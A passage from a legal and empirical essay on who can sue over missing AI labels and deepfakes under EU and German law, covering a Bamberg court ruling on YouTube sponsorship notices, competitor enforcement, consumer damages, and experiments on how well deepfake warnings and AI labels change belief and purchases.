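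A registered consumer organization thought this was too little. It objected to a video in which a financial influencer reviewed a broker that sponsored him, and to another in which a woman unpacked parcels from the online retailer Temu. In April 2025 it sent a warning letter about the first video to the Google company that runs YouTube. The company did not sign, and the organization sued.

It won on every point in LG Bamberg's *Kennzeichnungspflichten für bezahlte Werbung in Influencer-Videos* (2026), a March 11 decision by the regional court (*Landgericht*, or LG) in Bamberg, Bavaria. The court held that a notice "in real time" must run for all or most of the video. Google argued that the notice and the video only had to start together. The court replied that a one-second notice would then be enough, and that Google had not explained why it had chosen ten seconds.

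The notice's design was also a problem. It was small and gray, while a bright yellow bar with the broker's name ran across the width of the screen. Once the notice disappeared, it did not return, even if the viewer went back to the beginning. Since YouTube interrupts videos with commercials, a viewer could easily think the notice referred to them.

The organization did not have to show that any viewer had been misled. The court asked only whether a reasonably attentive consumer could easily overlook the notice. It found a breach of section 3a, ordered the company to stop, threatened the usual fines and awarded the organization €243.51 for its warning letter. The Bamberg case rested entirely on the wrong format, whereas in *TransUnion* the Supreme Court found no injury in a wrong format.

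The ruling only partly carries over to AI labels. Article 50 requires a clear notice by the time of first exposure and doesn't mention real time, so ten seconds at the start of a video may be enough for people who watch from the beginning. A viewer who skips to the middle is first exposed there, which gives a plaintiff some argument for a permanent notice. The court's statements about size, color and placement are easier to apply, because Article 50 also requires clarity.

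The ruling could also affect platforms. The influencers had not named their sponsors as German law requires, and the court held the Google company responsible for that omission too, reasoning that anyone who runs a platform where such breaches are likely must take reasonable steps to prevent them. EU law shields platforms from much liability for their users' content but lets courts order them to stop a breach. A consumer organization could therefore seek an order against a platform that keeps running an unlabeled deepfake advertisement after a complaint. However, Bamberg is a court of first instance, and other German judges may be less strict with platforms. In the United States, Section 230 would probably defeat such a suit.

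### Whether competitors may enforce the AI Act

Section 3a is not available when the law a company broke has its own complete system of sanctions. A company accused of omitting an AI label could argue that the AI Act is such a law, since it sets up supervisory authorities, fines and a complaint procedure and never mentions competitors. It could also argue that letting competitors sue would make the same violation riskier in Germany than in countries where they can't, although the EU wanted uniform rules.

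The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument about data protection in October 2024. A pharmacist who traded as Lindenapotheke sold medicines through Amazon. A competing pharmacist sued under German unfair competition law because customers had not explicitly consented to the use of their order data, which he regarded as health data. The detailed chapter on remedies in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't mention competitors either, but the court held that it does not prevent a country from letting them sue. The judges reasoned that such suits don't weaken the remedies of the people whose data is at stake and may stop many breaches at once. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for the competitor in March 2025.

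*Lindenapotheke* is a strong analogy. *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post about AI developers' duties toward copyright holders, points out that the AI Act's remedies are much less detailed than the GDPR's. If the GDPR's more detailed remedies leave room for competitors to sue, it is hard to see why the AI Act's should exclude them. Both laws also grant the right to complain "without prejudice" to other remedies.

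The analogy with the GDPR is imperfect because the GDPR gives individuals rights over their own data, while Article 50 gives viewers something vaguer. The court valued competitors' suits partly because they strengthen those data rights. An older case, *Muñoz* (2002), helps to fill the gap. A grape trader complained that a competitor was selling grapes under the wrong variety names, contrary to EU quality rules that public inspectors were supposed to enforce. The Court of Justice held that the trader must be able to enforce those rules in a civil court. The duty to name the right grape and the duty to disclose that a doctor is fake are similar enough that German judges will probably allow suits over Article 50, though only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

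### Warning letters sent for the money

German businesses are worried because missing AI labels are easy to spot online. Heuking's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) compares the situation with earlier waves of standardized letters to online shops over missing legal notices and price information. The unsettled definition of a deepfake adds to the risk, because small shops and influencers can't be sure which of their pictures need a label.

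Heuking thinks a plaintiff could argue that leaving an unlabeled deepfake online is a continuing breach, even if the company posted it years ago. The Commission says content generated before August 2, 2026, needs no label, although it encourages companies to add one. A judge could disagree, but a plaintiff who sued over older content would be taking a considerable risk.

Sending many warning letters is not abusive in itself, since there may be many breaches. A court looks for signs that the sender mainly wants something other than fair competition. A typical case would be a one-person web shop with sales of €3,000 a month that sends 200 letters through a lawyer. The shop has little at stake in the market and could not pay the legal costs if the recipients contested the claims.

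Signing in a hurry is risky for someone who gets such a letter, because the promise is a contract and can last for decades. If the letter is abusive, the recipient doesn't have to pay the sender's costs. The recipient can send a counter-warning demanding withdrawal of the claim, then ask a court to declare that the claim doesn't exist. A recipient who goes to court without sending a counter-warning may have to pay the costs of the case if the sender gives in at once. The recipient of an unjustified letter can also claim the expense of defending against it. A recipient who has already signed may be able to terminate the agreement and refuse to pay penalties.

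In 2020, German legislators removed much of the profit from warning letters. Competitors can no longer recover their lawyers' fees for letters about online breaches of information and labeling duties. In a first letter about such a breach, they also can't demand a promise backed by a penalty from a business with fewer than 100 employees. AI labels probably fall under these rules, though no court has confirmed it. The supplement company has 150 employees, so the second rule would not protect it, but the rival in Cologne would have to pay its own lawyer. The fee limit does not apply to associations, which is why the Bamberg plaintiff got its €243.51. Heuking's fear of mass letters therefore seems somewhat overstated, at least for letters from competitors.

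### What viewers and buyers can recover

An injunction protects future viewers. The people who have already watched the clip get nothing from it, and EU law offers them little else.

The closest guide is again data protection law. The GDPR, unlike the AI Act, gives individuals a claim for damages. Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings, and one man learned that it had linked him to a party he rejected. The service had not shared the guess with anyone, but he felt exposed and asked for €1,000. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR alone does not entitle a person to damages, and that the claimant must have suffered harm caused by the breach.

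This resembles *TransUnion*, but the court added that the harm does not have to meet a minimum level of seriousness. Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in November 2024, in a case about Facebook data that strangers had collected and published. It held that losing control of one's data is itself a harm and suggested about €100 as reasonable compensation. An American court would require much more than loss of control to find that a plaintiff has standing.

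The cardiologist could use this rule because her face and voice are personal data, but the retired teacher could not because the clip used none of his personal data. If the EU added a similar damages claim to the AI Act, the teacher would probably still fail because a breach alone would not be enough. The bus driver who believed the clip for a week might succeed if he could show real distress.

The buyer has a better route, because since 2022 German consumers have been able to claim damages when an unfair practice led them to buy something they otherwise wouldn't have. This right excludes breaches of section 3a, so she can't use that section to base her claim on Article 50. She can instead base it on the false endorsement, which is itself a misleading practice.

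Without a false endorsement, the buyer could argue that the company misled her by leaving out material information. Under Section 5b, information is material if EU rules require it in commercial communications, and she would say that the AI label qualifies. The company would answer that Article 50 covers deepfakes in general and isn't a rule about advertising. Her reading has some support in the text, but she would still have to show that the missing label could have affected her decision and that it led her to buy.

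She could also try section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, which allows damages for the breach of a law meant to protect individuals like the plaintiff. Wolters Kluwer's companion post makes this argument for copyright holders, relying partly on a 2023 ruling about Mercedes-Benz cars in which the Court of Justice held that EU emissions rules also protect the individual buyer of a car with illegal software. The argument is weaker for AI labels because Article 50 protects everyone who might see a deepfake, whereas a copyright holder can point to a specific right that the AI Act helps defend.

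The EU's 2020 Representative Actions Directive requires every member state to let approved organizations sue companies that harm consumers' collective interests by breaking certain EU laws. The European Commission's *Article 110* contains the amendment that added the AI Act to those laws, effective July 27, 2026. An organization seeking an injunction does not have to prove that any consumer lost anything or that the company was careless. So even in countries without anything like section 3a, an approved organization, not only the state, should be able to sue over a missing label that harms or could harm consumers.

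The directive also covers compensation, but a consumer organization can only collect what consumers could already claim under other rules. In Germany, at least 50 consumers must be affected, and each must sign up to be included. If 2,000 Germans had paid €79 for capsules because of the clip, an organization could argue that the fake endorsement misled them and seek €158,000 if they all registered. An American class action would normally include all of them unless they opted out.

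German associations can also sue to take away a company's profit if it broke the unfair competition rules intentionally or with gross negligence and profited at the expense of many buyers. This is seldom worth doing, because the association bears the risk of losing and the money goes to the federal budget.

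## Experiments on whether a label would have prevented the harm

Someone who wants money for a missing label usually has to show that a label would have changed someone's mind, though a German association can stop an unlabeled advertisement without showing this. The buyer of the heart capsules can testify that a label would have stopped her, but she has an interest in the answer. Researchers can test her claim on strangers by showing one group a fake with a label and another group the same fake without one. Any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the label.

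These results describe groups, but a civil court asks whether a label would more likely than not have prevented one plaintiff's harm. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), where families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects, the Ninth Circuit held that statistics alone could prove causation only if the drug had more than doubled the risk. Otherwise, at least half of the affected children would have had the defects anyway. By the same reasoning, statistics alone would prove causation for the buyer only if a label would have protected more than half of the people the unlabeled clip harmed.

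### Viewers who knew that the video was fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether a warning cancels the effect of a fake confession. In one experiment, 275 Americans watched a minute of what looked like secret footage from a bar, in which a fictional local official admitted taking a bribe. Some saw a real actor, and others saw a deepfake with a different man's face. Before the video, some read that deepfakes exist, some read that this video had been flagged as one, and some read nothing. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. In a later experiment, 223 people in Britain watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat.

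The table gives the share of each group who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| What people saw | Official | Influencer |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, warned that deepfakes exist | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Deepfake, warned that this video is one | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real video, no warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real video, falsely warned that it is a deepfake | 65.8% | 78.9% |
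| Incriminating words drowned out | 10.4% | Not tested |

About 87% of people who saw the fake official without a warning believed him guilty because of the video, compared with about 47% of those who saw the specific warning. If the warning never made anyone more inclined to believe the video, it would have prevented 46% of those beliefs. For the influencer the figure is 36%. Both are below half, so a plaintiff with no other evidence would lose under *Daubert*. But the two groups in the bribery comparison had only 37 and 34 people, so the true figure for the official could easily be above half.

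The buyer can also point out that she spent money, while the participants only gave an opinion. On a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), the fake official's average guilt rating fell from 2.14 without a warning to 0.62 with the specific warning, or roughly from "probably" to "maybe." A shopper who thinks a doctor maybe recommended some capsules has much less reason to pay $79 for them.

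In the bribery experiment, of the people who saw the deepfake after one of the two warnings, 47 accepted that it was fake, but 21 of those 47 still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty. Similarly, a label that weakens the cardiologist's defamation claim might not stop her patients from thinking less of her.

The official and the influencer are fictional, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that this may have affected how people treated the videos. Some participants may have taken the fake confession as a clue in a story. By contrast, a patient who wonders whether her own doctor sells capsules has other information to consider.

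*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two similar experiments with 1,250 people each, also about a fictional case. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a woman who said she had seen a local politician driving the car. A warning that the video was a deepfake and probably false lowered their ratings of his guilt. The warning accounted for about 13% of the variation in ratings in one experiment and 6% in the other. People who saw the video with the warning still rated him guiltier than people who never saw the video. The politician didn't appear in the fake, so a law that protects only the depicted person would not help him, though he could sue for defamation.

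In one of these experiments, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The warning reduced the guilt ratings much more when she was introduced as a doctor. This supports the capsule buyer's claim that a label would have undone a fake doctor's authority. However, participants had to look at the warning for at least five seconds before the video began, while labels on real platforms are often more like YouTube's small gray notice, which viewers can easily miss.

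A label's effect also depends on its wording. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarizes research by Wittenberg and colleagues on labels that describe how content was made and labels that warn it might mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the posts. A supplement company could argue that the law required it to write only "AI-generated," and that experiments with stronger warnings overstate the effect of that label.

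A thorough correction afterward may work better than a one-line label beforehand. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested homemade political deepfakes on 443 people. The fakes planted false memories of invented scandals and in some cases cut reported voting intention by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than the same misinformation in plain text. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting change in beliefs or memories after the researchers had explained the fakes to them. A person depicted in a deepfake could cite the follow-up when asking a court to order a correction. A defendant could cite the comparison with plain text to argue that the false claim caused the harm, whether or not AI was used.

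### Arguments written by AI

Labels seem to matter much less when the AI content is an argument. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies that few people had strong views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing.

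Reading the message raised support for the policy by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support differed by 0.11 points between readers who saw the AI label and those who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). At the end of that range most favorable to labels, the AI label would have removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. About 95% of readers in the AI group believed that an AI had written the text, so missing the label does not explain the small difference.

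The difference from the deepfake experiments makes sense because evidence for a policy is equally good whoever wrote it, but a confession is worthless if the person never made it. A voter who changed his mind after reading an unlabeled AI essay would therefore find it very hard to show that a label would have stopped him. The woman who stayed home because a deepfake of an elections official gave her the wrong election date has a much better case.

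Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in July 2024, and calling the AI an "expert" may have made people view it more favorably. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment with a different result, in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when the label credited them to AI instead of a human. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made a representative sample of British adults consider an article less accurate but had limited other effects. Proving that a label would have made a plaintiff more skeptical does not prove that she would have acted differently.

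### What labels do to the posts without them

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Half of the posts had AI images and half had human-made ones, and each half included both true and false claims. One group saw no labels. A second saw a label on every AI image, and a third saw labels of which one in three was wrong.

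People correctly rejected false posts with AI images 84.9% of the time when the images were labeled and 82.1% of the time when they were not. Labeling cut the share of people fooled from about 18% to 15%, so it protected only about one in six of those who would otherwise have been fooled, far fewer than in the deepfake experiments. One reason may be that the label described the picture, while the researchers asked about the claim in the caption, which can be true even when the picture is AI-generated.

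Labels also made people more likely to believe false posts with human-made images and less likely to believe true posts with labeled AI images. Overall, people who saw labels were very slightly worse at telling true posts from false ones than people who saw none. Psychologists call the increased belief in unlabeled false posts an implied truth effect, because people seem to infer that anything without a warning has passed a check. According to the literature review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), this effect persists even when researchers explain the labeling policy to participants.

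This partly supports Senator Josh Becker's argument that people who get used to labels will trust whatever lacks one. A recipient could use it to argue that a missing label does more harm in 2026 than it did a few years ago. But the clearest evidence concerns human-made photographs with false captions, and people who post those have no duty to add an AI label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also conclude that people used to labels are more likely to fall for unlabeled AI images. However, they compared correct labels with faulty ones, and people in the faulty group may have done worse simply because some useful labels were missing. They also note that an earlier study of AI labels on news headlines found no such spillover.

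### How often people miss a fake

The capsule buyer also has to persuade a court that it was understandable to mistake the clip for real. Recent measurements help her, especially for video. In *DF26* (2026), people sorted 30 videos into real and fake over 232 sessions. They recognized 76.0% of the real videos but only 52.6% of the fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two similar collections. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people judged 36 silent clips. They were right 60% of the time overall but spotted only 43% of the clips that Google's Veo 3 had made from written descriptions.

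AI voice clones also fool people. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, the median listener judged that a real recording and an AI clone of the speaker came from the same person in 83.3% of pairs, compared with 11.1% for recordings of two different people with similar voices. The listeners didn't know the speakers, however, and *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that people who know a voice well may be harder to fool. The cardiologist's longtime patients might therefore catch a clone that convinces strangers, which would reduce the harm to her practice but not to the company's customers.

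The evidence on still images is more mixed. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviewed nine earlier studies of fake faces and concluded that untrained people generally do little better than chance on good ones. But *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that 1,664 people classified 85.2% of portraits correctly in a test with AI-generated images made in July 2025. People on phones did somewhat worse than people on computers. Among phone users, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age, so a 65-year-old would on average score about 18 points lower than a 35-year-old. This difference matters for a product aimed at people with heart trouble, who are often older.

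If the cardiologist's clip fooled viewers as often as the fakes in *DF26* fooled participants, about 142,000 of the 300,000 viewers would have taken it for real. This would be strong evidence that the advertisement was likely to deceive, as California's Unfair Competition Law requires. It wouldn't identify which viewers were deceived, so it could not establish standing for any particular viewer or make a class of all viewers easier to certify. The company could also object that the study's videos differed from its own. The buyer could answer that the participants knew to look for fakes and could watch each video up to ten times, whereas she saw the clip while scrolling.

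### The liar's dividend

People also mistake real footage for AI. In the experiment by Sarfraz and colleagues, participants recognized genuine nature footage as real only about 48% of the time. This doubt helps anyone with something to hide. The benefit a public figure gets from dismissing a genuine recording or report as fake is called the "liar's dividend."

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, on whether politicians gain support by calling real scandals fake. Participants read about a real scandal or watched a video of it, then read a response in which the politician called the story fake. These false denials raised support, and worked better than silence or an apology, when people had read about the scandal, but they mostly failed when people had seen a video. They also did not reduce general trust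 in the media, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to sue over lost public trust.

The journal accepted that paper in December 2023, before convincing AI video was widely available, so video may protect the truth less well now. The experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky offer one sign of this. When a false warning said that the genuine bribery video was a deepfake, the share who believed the official guilty because of the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. The same false warning barely helped the influencer.

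Public figures have already dismissed recordings as AI-generated. *CivicBench* (2026) cites a September 2025 Associated Press report that President Trump said a video of items being thrown from the White House was AI, after his team had indicated it was real. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines a case in Sudan, where a man named Ardol said that a recording of himself was AI-generated. Most commenters rejected the claim. Some argued that AI could not have produced the insider jokes and local jargon, but that argument gets weaker as the technology improves.

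The liar's dividend harms people who are telling the truth, such as an employee whose recording of a boss's threats nobody believes. Her injury is real, but there is no missing label for her to sue over, and she could not trace her loss to any one fake. If the boss publicly accuses her of faking the recording, she may have a defamation claim, because the accusation is false. Labeling more AI content would help her only if it made people trust unlabeled recordings more, and that implied truth effect also helps unlabeled fakes. Proof that her recording is authentic would help her more directly. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention that YouTube can show a "Captured with a camera" notice when a file's signed metadata confirms its origin.

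### Whether buyers would have paid less

The $10 price premium on the AI print was based on the assumption that honest labeling makes a picture less valuable. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested a version of that assumption with real payments. The 1,025 participants designed or bought small computer games, and only some buyers learned whether a human or an AI had designed a game.

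Buyers who weren't told which games AI had designed were willing to pay 6.8 cents more for those games than for human-designed ones, and buyers who were told were willing to pay 6.0 cents more. The difference between the two premiums was well within chance. Buyers who weren't told couldn't distinguish the two kinds of game, and gave both a nearly 60% chance of having a human designer. These figures suggest that a seller who hid the AI's role would not have cost buyers any money. However, the human designers had also used an AI coding tool, so the experiment did not compare AI-designed games with games made without AI. Buyers of art may care more than these buyers did about who made it.

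Research on attitudes suggests that labels affect how people judge content. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust, and another in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower when the label credited them to AI. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who see unlabeled pictures tend to assume that humans made the ones they like. That supports a buyer who says she assumed a person had made her print. These studies don't measure the dollar value of that assumption, and Conlon and Schwardmann's results are a reason not to estimate it from what people say they like.

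Other research concerns sellers who lie about using AI. In *AI-washing* (2025), participants gave a rating of 2.12 to a company that falsely denied using AI and 3.39 to one that truthfully denied it. The difference is large, but it combines dislike of the lie with dislike of AI.

Evidence is divided on whether disclosing AI use makes ads less effective. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* describes a field test in which disclosure reduced clicks by about 31.5%. If that held generally, an advertiser who left the label off would get about 1,000 clicks for every 685 that went to a rival who labeled the same ad. A competitor suing over a missing label would need a figure like this. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports a drop of 2.23 percentage points across eight studies, with a stronger effect for handmade products. But TV Technology's *Study*, which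 a company accused of omitting a label would cite, describes a test of four kinds of label on 900 Americans that found no decline in how well video ads performed.

The largest experiment, *When AI Disclosure Backfires* by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, tracked actual purchases in a trial with 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales platform. Some product pages carried a summary of customer reviews, with or without the words "AI-Generated." When the summary listed both strengths and weaknesses, users who saw the label bought 38 cars and those who didn't bought 70, in groups of roughly 22,000 people. Yet the label increased appointments with dealers. The researchers think people trusted the AI to have read many reviews, and so took the weaknesses more seriously when it was time to pay. When the summary listed only strengths, the label made almost no difference, with 87 purchases against 85.

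That result would complicate the capsule buyer's case. It shows that a label can change what people buy, but apparently because they trusted the AI more, while she claims that a label would have made her trust the clip less. People can also see a label without taking it as a warning. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested AI shopping assistants on 2,012 people, and the researchers suspect that shoppers noticed the "Sponsored" tags on products without realizing that the chatbot was trying to sell them those products.

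The best evidence for a particular lawsuit would be an experiment on the actual advertisement. The buyer's lawyers could show the cardiologist's clip to 2,000 people who take heart medication, with a label for half of them, and offer everyone the capsules at $79. If 80 of the 1,000 people who saw no label ordered a bottle, and 30 of the 1,000 who saw the label did, the label would have stopped 50 of 80 purchases, or 62.5%, which is enough to satisfy *Daubert* without other evidence. If 50 people in the labeled group ordered, the figure would be 37.5%, and the buyer would need more evidence, such as a message she sent a friend that week saying she was buying the capsules because a cardiologist had recommended them.
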